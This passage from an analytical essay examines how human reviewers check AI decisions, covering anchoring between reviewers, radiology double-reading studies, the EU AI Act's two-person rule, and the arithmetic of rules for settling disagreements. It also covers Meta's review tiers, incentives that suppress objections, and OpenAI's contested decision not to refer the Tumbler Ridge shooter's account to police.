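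In the income task with three advisers, participants who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong and 60% of the time when just one adviser sided with them. The other two tasks showed the same pattern: the rate rose from 42% to 75% in one and from 32% to 65% in the other.

It was reasonable for participants to follow the advisers, who were more accurate than they were. In the income task, when participants were wrong and the unanimous advice was right, they accepted it 90% of the time. But recording a verdict first did not reliably protect it. All the participants had done so, and many abandoned their verdict as soon as they saw that the advisers agreed with each other. A review system should therefore keep the original verdict even if the reviewer changes it later, and show any dissent among the earlier verdicts as well as the majority view.

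Extra opinions can also make people too sceptical of an AI's advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI. Always adding a second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but more likely to reject it when it was right. In the first experiment, accuracy didn't change significantly and decisions took longer. In the third, people who could ask for a second opinion followed less of the AI's bad advice without rejecting more of its good advice, but only in the version where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

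Lu and colleagues found similar effects whether they said the second opinion came from another person or another AI. The label mattered more to radiologists in Strasbourg.

### Telling the second reader who went first

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists each read all 220 cases as second readers, making 1,760 double readings when each breast is counted separately. The study randomized, for every case, whether the first reader was an AI system or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which. The first reader's marks appeared as identical boxes whether they came from the AI or a radiologist. The second reader could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones, and then made the final decision.

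Every second reader saw the first reader's marks, so we can't tell from the study what effect blinding would have had. The study does show how experts treat marks they believe came from an AI.

Agreement was 0.93 between two radiologists and 0.80 between the AI and a radiologist, though these figures may not be exact because the paper's table of outcomes implies slightly lower overall agreement than its text. As a first reader, the AI had about the same sensitivity as the radiologists but raised many more false alarms, with a specificity of 71.5% against their average of 84.5%. Much of the extra disagreement therefore came from second readers correctly rejecting the AI's false alarms.

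The second reading didn't remove all of the extra errors. When the AI had read first, sensitivity after the second reading was 85.2% and specificity was 79.5%, compared with 90.7% and 83.6% when a radiologist had read first.

Second readers corrected more of the AI's errors when they knew they were checking an AI's work. They made corrections in 19.1% of readings when the source was disclosed and 13.6% when it was hidden, corresponding to 84 and 60 corrections out of 440 readings each. Both percentages include readings with nothing to correct, so they don't measure the share of the AI's errors that second readers caught.

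Sossavi and colleagues also compared AI and human first readings that were equally right or wrong. The odds that the second reader reached the correct decision were 2.14 times as high after an AI reading as after a human one, mainly because second readers rejected the AI's false alarms. They may have had a healthy suspicion of machines, but the AI's false alarms may have been easier to recognise. They dismissed 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. Disclosure multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.58, and this effect is more convincing because who was told was decided at random.

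Suspicion also did harm. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human first reader had marked. Hiding the source would probably not have prevented this, since six of the 13 dismissals happened when it was hidden. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours were subtle, that the boxes were sometimes the wrong size, and that false alarms may have worn readers down.

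The study also provides a measured error correlation. In 368 readings of breasts with cancer, first readers missed the cancer in 52 and second readers missed it in 45. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed it in about six readings. Both missed it in 32, a correlation of about 0.6, which is a little worse than in the invented example. Some of those tumours were probably close to invisible, and in other cases the second reader may have looked less carefully after seeing no mark. Only a comparison with blinded readers could separate the two explanations.

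Organisations can hide the source of a first review from the second reviewer. In a trial described in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists could hardly tell whether a first report came from an AI or a junior colleague. They guessed correctly in 26.8% of cases, guessed wrongly in 24.9% and were unsure in the rest.

The Strasbourg results support telling reviewers that what they are seeing came from an AI, but they come from four readers at one hospital and an AI that raised a lot of false alarms. Those readers had received a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes. The label made little difference to the film-review participants, who were ordinary online workers. It is probably most useful to people who know what that AI tends to get wrong. The same label might lead reviewers to defer to a more accurate AI,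 so an organisation should test disclosure with its own reviewers and AI.

### What there is to gain from sharing

A first reviewer often finds information that the second one needs. She may have recognised a song lyric, or read an account's earlier messages and seen that the user was writing a novel. If the system hides all of this, the second reviewer has to repeat the search or decide without the context. The system can instead pass on the evidence and withhold the verdict. This works well for account histories and links to sources, but less well for a box drawn on a mammogram, because the box is evidence that also conveys the first reviewer's opinion.

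Sharing also saves time. In the Swedish experiment, average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds per case when the radiologists could see the AI's output. Higher agreement means less work for the upper tier, too. De Vries and colleagues estimated that a pair of readers with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. But sending fewer cases up can leave more errors uncorrected. In the invented example, the correlated pair sends about 93 fewer cases to the upper tier and leaves about 47 more errors.

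The best argument for sharing may be that people learn from it. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers, so they see how experienced colleagues judge each case. Moderators who never find out what their colleagues decided can't learn from them.

Most of these benefits remain if the second reviewer sees the first verdict only after recording their own. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes such a procedure for two people who check the results of reproduced machine-learning experiments. Each records a judgement and the supporting evidence before they compare notes. Both must then endorse the final label and the reasons for it, and they may not present an unresolved case as agreed. A moderation team could likewise hide the first verdict until the second is saved. It would lose most of the time savings but keep the learning. It could also compare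 verdicts before and after the reveal to measure how often reviewers influence each other and, in a sample with known answers, how often that influence makes a verdict worse.

Unlike second reviewers, people who settle disputes need to know what the dispute is about. In the NHS, arbitrators can see both earlier opinions, as Warren and colleagues describe.

### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

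The EU's AI Act will require two human checks for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a station camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), as adopted in 2024, the organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person requirement has broad exceptions. It doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are some of the main uses of the technology. Systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates, aren't in this category of high-risk AI.

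The rule has not yet taken effect. The Act's duties for this category were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the new date covers biometrics. It adds that high-risk systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate provision applies to systems intended for public authorities.

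Article 14(5) says "separately", but it doesn't require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second. An organisation could arguably comply by having the second person click "confirm" directly below a colleague's confirmation. If each person would miss 20% of false matches, 4% would get past both if their errors were unrelated, and 12% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Hiding the first answer should bring the rate closer to 4% without extra staff.

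## Choosing a rule for settling disagreements

Under the two-person rule in Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a face match if either person refuses to confirm it, so one objection is enough to set the AI decision aside. This protects people whom the AI has wrongly matched, but a mistaken objection harms anyone whom acting on the match would have protected.

Other rules balance the drawbacks differently, and the table shows by how much for the invented example of 1,000 AI decisions. It assumes that reviewers, as before, object to 80% of the 50 wrong decisions and 10% of the 950 right ones, and that their errors are unrelated. If their errors were correlated, the rules' results would differ less, because reviewers who always make the same mistakes reach the same result under any rule.

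| Rule | Wrong AI decisions reversed | Right AI decisions reversed | Errors left | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 40 | 95 | 105 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, one objection is enough | 48 | about 181 | about 183 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 32 | about 10 | about 28 | 2,000 |
| Majority of three | about 45 | about 27 | about 32 | 3,000 |
| Third reviewer only when two disagree | about 45 | about 27 | about 32 | 2,187 |
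| Infallible senior reviewer when two disagree | 48 | about 10 | about 12 | 2,187 |

### Who pays for each rule's mistakes

If one objection is enough to reverse a decision, only 2 of the AI's errors remain, but the reviewers also reverse about 181 correct decisions. If the AI was removing threats, the reviewers restore about 181 real ones, and the people targeted bear the harm. If it was clearing mammograms, about 181 healthy women are called back for tests. The Dutch screening programme accepted unnecessary recalls of this kind when it recalled every woman on whom its readers disagreed.

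When both must object, the reviewers reverse only about 10 right decisions but leave 18 AI errors in place. Those errors harm the people whose harmless posts stay down, or the women whose cancers the AI missed. This rule can also take far fewer reviews than the table suggests, because the second reviewer needs to see only the 135 cases the first one objected to, for a total of 1,135 reviews. But the second reviewer would then know the first verdict from receiving the case, unless the organisation mixed in cases the first had not objected to.

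A majority vote of three reviewers falls between these two rules. A third vote can't change the result when the first two agree, so calling in the third reviewer only for disagreements gives the same verdicts with 813 fewer reviews.

Sending the 187 disputes to a third reviewer leaves more errors in total than requiring both reviewers to object before overturning a decision. Only 16 of the disputes concern a real AI error. The third reviewer fixes about 13 of those but wrongly reverses about 17 of the 171 correct decisions in dispute. She also never sees the 2 AI errors that both reviewers missed, or the roughly 10 correct decisions that both objected to.

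Whether the third reviewer is worth having depends on *r*, the damage from leaving an AI error in place divided by the damage from reversing a right decision. A majority and a rule that both must object do equal damage when

5.2r + 26.6 = 18r + 9.5

which gives an r of about 1.3. Below that, requiring both to object does less damage. Above it, a majority is better, until r reaches about 48 and it becomes worth acting on a single objection. Cancer screening might reach that higher threshold, but spam removal would not. These thresholds ignore the cost of reviewers' time and apply only to the invented figures, but a team can repeat the calculation with its own error rates.

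### Discussion and binding decisions

Discussion to consensus has no row in the table because its results depend on who persuades whom. If the reviewers always talked their way to the right answer, they would do as well as the infallible senior reviewer. If the more confident person always won, and confidence were unrelated to being right, the pair would fix 40 errors and reverse 95 right decisions, the same as one reviewer working alone, for twice the work. If the pair tends to play safe, discussion turns into one of the two-reviewer rules, and the harm shifts to whichever side the safe choice disfavours. A team that uses discussion should therefore save both original verdicts so it can see which way the conversations tend to go.

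If a senior reviewer's decision is binding, people at least know in advance who is responsible for it. But real senior reviewers make mistakes. One who would object to 90% of wrong AI decisions and 5% of right ones would leave about 22 errors after settling the 187 disputes, compared with 12 for an infallible senior reviewer. The number of errors also depends on which cases the senior reviewer sees. Most of those 12 errors come from both reviewers objecting to a right decision, and the senior reviewer never sees these cases because the two agreed. If the infallible senior reviewer also checked the 42 or so cases where both objected, only the 2 errors that both missed would remain.

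Giving one person the final decision also concentrates the risk of error. If she misunderstands a rule, she will settle every dispute about it the same wrong way, and the same people will lose each time.

### How a chain comes to favour one outcome

Organisations often add tiers without asking what the combined rule has become. Consider a chain in which every AI removal must pass each tier, and any reviewer can end the case by restoring the post. Let *a* be the chance that a reviewer upholds a right removal and *b* the chance that a reviewer upholds a wrong one. If errors are unrelated, the shares that survive *k* tiers are:

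right removals still standing = aᵏ

wrong removals still standing = bᵏ

In the invented example, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2. The last column of the table shows the number of right removals each new tier cancels divided by the number of wrong removals it cancels.

| Tiers | Right removals standing (of 950) | Wrong removals standing (of 50) | Right removals cancelled per wrong one, at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
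| 1 | 855 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 2 | about 770 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | about 693 | 0.4 | 48 |
| 4 | about 623 | 0.1 | 216 |

Each tier wrongly restores more posts for every one it rightly restores, and this ratio grows by a factor of a/b, or 4.5 here, from one tier to the next. The first tier corrects most of the wrong removals, so later tiers have few left to find but still overturn some of the right ones. By the fourth tier, the platform has restored about 327 posts that broke its rules and nearly 50 that didn't, even though no individual reviewer has become more lenient.

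Better reviewers slow the drift, but even if each tier upheld 98.5% of correct removals, five tiers would cancel about 7% of them. Correlated errors also slow the drift. Nothing in the chain can reverse it, because reviewers see only the removals that are still standing and can't reinstate one that an earlier tier cancelled.

The same arithmetic works in the opposite direction when any tier can trigger the serious outcome. Suppose five people in turn look at a harmless account and each has a 10% chance of referring it to the police. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

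Meta's cross-check is a real example of a one-sided chain. The Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found that Meta had not tracked whether cross-check made decisions more accurate. An organisation that wants several tiers without this drift needs to let later reviewers correct mistakes in both directions. It could have them review a share of the cases that earlier tiers closed, or it could count votes for both outcomes.

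### Meta's Dynamic Multi Review

Meta's Dynamic Multi Review is a system of the second kind. It sends reviewed cases back for more reviews until a majority agrees. The number of reviews a case needs depends on how fast the content is spreading, how many views it has and how much harm it could do. Meta's examples of harmful content are possible violations of its rules on sexual exploitation and on dangerous individuals and organisations. The page describing the system dates from November 2024, although much of its other material describes the company's practices in 2021.

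Requiring three matching verdicts instead of two reduces both missed AI errors and wrong reversals, whereas lengthening a one-sided chain reduces one and increases the other. In the invented example, suppose a case closes once three reviewers have given the same verdict, which takes three to five reviews. The reviewers would fix about 47 of the 50 AI errors and reverse about 8 right decisions, leaving about 11 errors. That is slightly better than having an infallible senior reviewer settle disputes between two people. It takes about 3,300 reviews, because most cases close after three.

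Adding votes helps only if each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong about the case. When most reviewers misread a coded insult or a regional joke, adding votes makes a wrong decision more likely. Meta's factors concern the stakes, so the system collects extra votes where an error would do the most damage, which isn't necessarily where they help most. Meta's description doesn't give the number of votes required or the resulting error rates.

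In March 2025, Meta's cross-check teams asked the Oversight Board how to protect more users from wrongful enforcement. According to the *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), the outcome included further investment in Dynamic Multi Review, while Meta's most specialised reviewers continued to handle highly sensitive content such as activism and journalism.

The current state of Dynamic Multi Review is less clear. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) announced a gradual move to AI-first enforcement, with people still making the most complex and high-impact decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. The announcement doesn't mention Dynamic Multi Review, and neither does the summary of Meta's next half-yearly update, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), published the same day.

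Language models replaced people for about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta reportedly wants the share to pass 90% for some types of content, and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* gives the deadline as the end of 2026. Meta says its models make 13% fewer enforcement errors than people, but one insider told the Financial Times that they still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

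Dynamic Multi Review may therefore still be used for a shrinking set of human-reviewed cases, or models may now supply some of its votes. If those votes came from five copies of one model, the copies would tend to make the same mistake, and a majority vote would be little better than a single copy's decision.

### Three protocols from 2026

Researchers who build tests for AI systems must also choose a rule for settling disagreements, though on a smaller scale, and they usually report what they did. Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, had people score social-media posts written by an AI. Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *OMIBench*, had experts check science-olympiad problems and their worked solutions. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, had people check questions designed to reveal whether AI tutors undermine students' learning.

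| Protocol | When a third person steps in | What the third person does | Disagreements reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Scores differ by two or more points, or reviewers differ on whether a post has a violation | Judges the post without seeing the earlier scores | 129 over scores and 120 over violations, in 201 posts |
| Chen and colleagues | Ratings differ by two or more points, or reviewers differ on whether an item is valid | Reads the full history and issues a binding decision | No count; kappa about 0.86 |
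| Hazra and colleagues | Two reviewers discuss the item and still disagree | Gives the final label | No count of discussions; two later counts below |

In the *AEGIX PULSE* study, 201 of the 240 posts went to the third reviewer, so escalation was routine. Kappa between the first two reviewers was 0 on both main measures. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all scores are alike, but these reviewers differed by at least two points on a five-point scale 129 times, which is serious disagreement. A third opinion can settle such disagreements without showing who was right. Zhao and colleagues concluded that they needed clearer scoring criteria and better calibration of their reviewers.

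They also used the term "third review" for two different rules. Violations had only two possible answers, so the third reviewer's answer always created a two-to-one majority. For scores, the third reviewer's number replaced both earlier ones. If the first two reviewers gave a post 1 and 3 and the third gave it 5, the final score would be 5. Taking the median of the three scores would have kept some of the information from the first two reviews. Zhao and colleagues did this with the three scores from their AI judge.

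The senior expert in *OMIBench* could keep the first annotator's version, adopt the second reviewer's changes or rewrite the item with a supporting explanation. Rewriting is useful when both earlier reviewers are wrong, which a vote between their verdicts can't correct. The history also helps the expert see what the dispute is about, such as an ambiguous diagram that only one reviewer noticed. However, the expert may anchor on whichever reviewer argued better. Chen and colleagues partly guarded against this by having senior reviewers recheck a random 5% of items each week without knowing who had annotated them. Unlike escalation, these checks could catch errors that both earlier reviewers had missed.

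Having reviewers talk first, as in *SAFETUTORS*, is a sensible way to deal with oversights, because one reviewer can point to the line the other skipped without involving anyone else. But without knowing how many discussions there were or who changed their mind, readers can't tell whether the reviewers found the right answers or just settled on the more persistent reviewer's answers.

*SAFETUTORS* does count two other kinds of dispute. Three crowd workers voted on each of 3,600 items, with "unsure" as one of three options, and the 152 items (4.2%) without a majority went to a senior researcher. In a separate check of AI tutors' answers, a third reviewer stepped in when both of the first two were unsure. Other teams could also escalate these cases, because a system that escalates only disagreements would treat two "unsure" votes as agreement and close the case.

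None of the three papers compared its protocol with another on the same items. The kappa in *OMIBench* is probably high largely because a physics solution is easier to check than a post's fit with a brand. The choice of rule should depend on why the reviewers disagree. If one may have missed something, it makes sense to let them talk or to show the third reviewer everything. A blind third review is better for finding out whether trained people can apply the standard consistently. A third reviewer could serve both purposes by recording a blind verdict before opening the history, which would add little time in a queue of 187 cases.

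### Keeping a split verdict on record

Research teams can discard a difficult item, which hospitals and platforms can't do. Hazra and colleagues found 57 conflicts in 1,500 items, where students had judged a question valid in an early check but doctoral students later thought it didn't match its assigned risk. A senior researcher investigated the conflicts. The team removed 21 questions that missed their target. The other 36 were sound but could reasonably belong to more than one category, so the team kept them and flagged them as such.

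That flag preserves the fact that reviewers disagreed, which every rule in this section would erase. If three reviewers split two to one over a quoted lyric that the policy doesn't clearly cover, the log may record only "threat". The policy team can't tell this case from one in which all three agreed, so it has no reason to clarify the rule. Anyone who hears the poster's appeal will start out thinking the violation was clearer than it was. An AI system trained on the log will treat the disputed lyric as a plain threat. This is a practical concern at Meta, whose moderation models train on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder.

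When reviewers disagree about the standard, the verdict may depend on who was working that day. If half the team would remove the post, a panel of three is as likely to keep it as to remove it, however carefully its members read. Treating the majority verdict as correct would then distort the dissenter's accuracy score.

Even when reviewers are split, someone has to leave a post up or take it down, recall a patient or send her home, call the police or not. If they decline to decide, the default action takes effect, and that can also harm people. Reviewers who can mark a case as "split" and move on may start doing so for cases that are merely unpleasant or tedious.

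This is a good argument against leaving cases undecided, but not against recording the split. The Oversight Board decides cases and also records disagreement among its members. In a 2025 decision about two posts on immigration, listed in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, "the majority of the Board" found that the posts broke Meta's hate-speech rules and said that Meta should take them down. Readers can see that some members disagreed, but this doesn't weaken the instruction to Meta.

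A more serious objection is that most disagreements reveal nothing about the standard. In the invented example, all 187 disputes arise because one reviewer made a mistake, and labelling them "contested" would make it harder to find the few rules that need attention. The record therefore has to include what the reviewers disagreed about, so that mistakes can be told apart from problems with the standard. The senior researcher in *SAFETUTORS* made this distinction after the fact. A moderation team could make it during the review by asking each reviewer which words in the post and which line of the policy decided the matter. If they cite the same words but read the policy differently, the standard is probably at fault.

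For those cases, the organisation can decide in advance which side prevails, based on who a mistake would harm. It might leave disputed lyrics up but temporarily limit the reach of a disputed threat against a named person. People in the same position would then be treated the same whoever was on shift, and the policy team would have a list of cases to reopen once it had clarified the rule.

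## Getting a reviewer's dissent to someone who can act on it

A list of disputed cases is useful only if someone who can change the rule reads it. A single objection also has some way to travel. Between a wrong AI decision and its correction there are usually six steps:

1. The reviewer notices the error.
2. She speaks up.
3. The software or a colleague records her dissent and her reasons.
4. The case moves up to someone with the authority to change the decision.
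5. That person reads her reasons.
6. The outcome changes.

The table follows the 50 wrong AI decisions from the invented example through these steps. The reviewer notices 80% of them, as before. The other percentages are also invented, and none looks alarming by itself.

| Step | Share that gets through | Wrong AI decisions still on course for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer notices | 80% | 40 |
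| Reviewer speaks up | 85% | 34 |
| Dissent goes on record | 90% | about 31 |
| Case moves up | 80% | about 24 |
| Decider reads the reasons | 85% | about 21 |
| Outcome changes | 80% | about 17 |

No step loses more than a fifth of the cases that reach it, but two-thirds of the AI's errors still go uncorrected. A manager who inspected any one step would probably find it working reasonably well.

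Because the shares multiply, raising any of the three 80% steps to 100% has the same effect, about 21 corrections instead of 17. Escalating every recorded objection is a sensible place to start because it may need only a software change. The other two steps can't reach 100%, since no training will make reviewers notice every error and senior people will always reject some sound objections. The gain from escalation would be smaller if the extra objections were mostly vague ones that the decider would reject anyway.

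### What speaking up costs a reviewer

An approval usually closes the case, so nobody checks it for mistakes, whereas an objection goes to someone who may reject it. In the invented example, an infallible upper tier dismisses 95 of the careful reviewer's 135 objections, so her file shows 95 mistakes, while the file of a colleague who approves everything without reading it shows none.

Rechecking approvals as well as objections removes that imbalance, but the score can still push her towards silence. Suppose a quality team rechecks every case and gives a point for each verdict that matches the correct one. If she thinks there is a chance *q* that the AI is wrong, she can expect q points for objecting and 1 − q for approving. She does best by objecting only when q is above 50%. The organisation wants her to object whenever the expected damage from staying silent is greater:

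q × r > 1 − q, which means q > 1 / (1 + r)

Here r is again the damage from leaving an AI error in place divided by the damage from reversing a right decision. If r is 9, she should object whenever she sees more than a 10% chance of an error. The score rewards her for keeping quiet when she sees a chance between 10% and 50%. A score that adds r points for a sound objection and subtracts one point for a mistaken one would give her the right threshold. If an upper tier checks objections before they take effect, a mistaken one may take up only a few minutes of a senior reviewer's time, and she should object at an even lower chance of error.

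Scoring a reviewer against the majority of her colleagues also penalises her when she is the only one who recognises a coded insult, even though that may be her most useful dissent of the week.

Objecting also takes longer than approving. If an approval takes one minute and an objection, with its written reasons, takes six, her 135 objections add about 11 hours to a job that would otherwise take about 17. A reviewer with a daily quota has to make up that time herself unless the quota allows for it. Dropping the written reasons would save the time but leave the upper tier with nothing to read. A short form on which she records which words and which rule decided the matter is a reasonable compromise.

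It's hard to know how many objections these incentives suppress, because there is no record of a doubt that a reviewer keeps to herself. Planted errors can show that a reviewer let something through, but not whether she missed it or noticed it and decided not to mention it.

Employees who disagree with their company's leaders may risk more than a quality score. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk. TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’* describes agreements that reportedly put departing OpenAI employees' vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the provision and would change it. All the signatories who still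 worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter was about AI risk in general, and anonymity is evidence that the signatories feared retaliation, not that it happened, but a content investigator at the same company might reasonably have had the same fear.

### Automatic escalation and a manager's discretion

With automatic escalation, a case moves up when the software detects a condition such as conflicting verdicts. The English screening centres described earlier worked this way, so no reader had to persuade a manager that her doubt deserved attention. With discretionary escalation, a team leader reads the objection and decides whether to pass it on.

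Giving the team leader discretion over which objections to pass on can reduce the upper tier's workload. Suppose the leader passes on 80% of the 40 sound objections in the invented example and 30% of the 95 mistaken ones. The upper tier then receives about 60 cases instead of 135, but 8 AI errors go uncorrected. That saves about nine senior reviews for each uncorrected error, which is probably an acceptable trade-off for spam but almost certainly not for threats to someone's life.

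The statistics would make the arrangement look better than it is. The upper tier would now reverse 53% of the decisions it received, up from 30%, and might credit the team leader with sending only good cases. The 8 lost errors would not appear in any record. A team leader who replies "leave it" in a chat message doesn't create one. Sometimes that team leader also approved the original decision or is responsible for the backlog.

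An organisation can keep much of the saving without this blind spot. It can let the team leader lower a case's priority or add a comment, but not stop the case. Or it can let the team leader stop cases, provided that every refusal is logged and a random sample goes to the upper tier. Fully automatic escalation needs enough senior staff, because cases that time out in the queue are in effect refused without anyone having decided to refuse them.

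OpenAI uses something close to each method for different kinds of content. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, so an employee who finds some doesn't have to convince anyone that reporting it is justified. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. For threats of violence, the company sets its own standard. Mint, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that it usually made roughly 15 to 30 police referrals a year before the changes described below. The two problems differ in how common they are and how easily software can recognise them, so the gap between the numbers is little evidence of whether either is right.

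### The account OpenAI flagged in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), drawing on unnamed sources, reported that over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees argued over the account. Some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders only banned the account. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

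She opened a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on material from her chat history, describes repeated conversations between June 2025 and February 2026 about building and using firearms. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. The public learned about the employees' objections 11 days later.

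In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the flag, the human review and the ban (O'Leary, 2026). She said that the review had considered whether to involve the police, and that OpenAI had not seen "credible and imminent planning" at the time. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but it found the second account only after the killer's name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under its newer criteria. Her letter doesn't mention any disagreement among staff. DW quotes an April letter in which Altman apologised for not alerting the police.

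Accounts of what the reviewers concluded and who overruled them are still allegations. Seven families sued on 29 April. According to Michigan Public (2026), one complaint alleges that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. Thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* describes their additional claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overrode the investigators. Chris Lehane, a former political strategist, heads that team. The plaintiffs make the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision, and denied that public relations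 played any role.

There are now four versions of who makes these decisions at OpenAI:

| Who decides | Where the version comes from |
|---|---|
| The company's leaders | Press reports based on unnamed employees |
| Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | The September lawsuits; OpenAI denies that Lehane was involved |
| The investigations and legal teams, which both report to Kwon | Kwon's statement |
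| Experts on the legal team | Testimony by OpenAI's Brian Fishman to a British public inquiry |

The fourth version comes from Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, a report on hearings about a 2024 knife attack in England. The last two versions are compatible, and the first is vague enough to fit any of the others. According to press accounts, the investigations team wanted more referrals and the legal team wanted fewer, so in Kwon's version both sides of the argument answer to the same executive.

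British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts their suit as the 38th filed in that court over the shooting. Its first claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case that gave psychotherapists a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. Sharma notes that no court has applied that duty to an AI company. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in November that it should not have to meet a psychotherapist's standard. *Tarasoff* also involved a dissent of sorts. The therapist had asked the campus police to detain his patient, and after they let the patient go, the therapist's superior ordered that nobody take further action.

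CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the release of the ChatGPT logs, with limited redactions, on 3 December. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* gives the unsealing date as 8 December. The logs should help outsiders judge how credible the threat looked, but they won't show what the reviewers recommended or what their leaders read.

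### A dispute about the threshold

If the press accounts are right, employees noticed the danger, spoke up, and got the case to leaders who could have called the police. It isn't public whether those leaders read the conversations or only a summary. Either way, a faster escalation route or a braver reviewer would probably have made no difference, because the leaders already had the case.

A threat must be both credible and imminent to meet the "credible and imminent" standard. The shooting took place eight months after the ban. Read literally, the standard excludes someone who will attack in eight months, however serious she is. The leaders may have applied it correctly and still made a decision that the company now says it would not repeat.

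According to Mint's summary, OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 to work out criteria for police referrals, using about ten cases. The investigators pushed for many more referrals. The legal team wanted more privacy for users, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed internally. The group looked at the case of a Tennessee high-school student whom OpenAI had reported for apparently planning a school shooting. Employees also debated the case of a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded photos of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him.

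Using real cases was a good way to find out where people disagreed. But if the people who set the threshold also decide each disputed case, an objection to the threshold goes to the people least likely to think it needs changing. An employee who believes that "imminent" is the wrong test can lose arguments about ten accounts without anyone ruling on the test itself. A separate route for objections to the standard would at least require someone to rule on it.

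### The case against reporting more

The legal team's case is stronger than it seems after a massacre. OpenAI reportedly worried that police turning up unannounced would distress a young person and their family. Most people who write about violence to a chatbot will never hurt anyone, so even careful reviewers would refer many more harmless people than dangerous ones.

Suppose 10,000 flagged accounts include 10 whose owners will attack someone. These figures are invented, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

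| Standard | Future attackers referred | Harmless people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 of 10 | about 100 (1%) |
| Looser | 9 of 10 | about 500 (5%) |

Under the strict standard, about one referral in 14 concerns a real attacker. Loosening it finds one more attacker and sends police to about 400 more harmless people. Many readers would accept that to prevent a school shooting, but they might hesitate if the officers were armed, or if 500 referrals left too little time to look properly at any of them. People who feared a police visit might also stop telling anyone, including a chatbot, about violent thoughts they wanted help with.

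Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life, but it may also have led to a man being jailed over messages that would read differently in full. An organisation that reports more people should at least send the police the whole exchange.

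YouTube's head of UK public policy made a related argument at the British inquiry, testifying that it would be impractical to report every piece of hate speech the company removes (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). That is plausible, but hate speech is far more common than apparent plans for a shooting. With 15 to 30 cases a year worldwide, OpenAI could have reported several times as many without overwhelming anyone.

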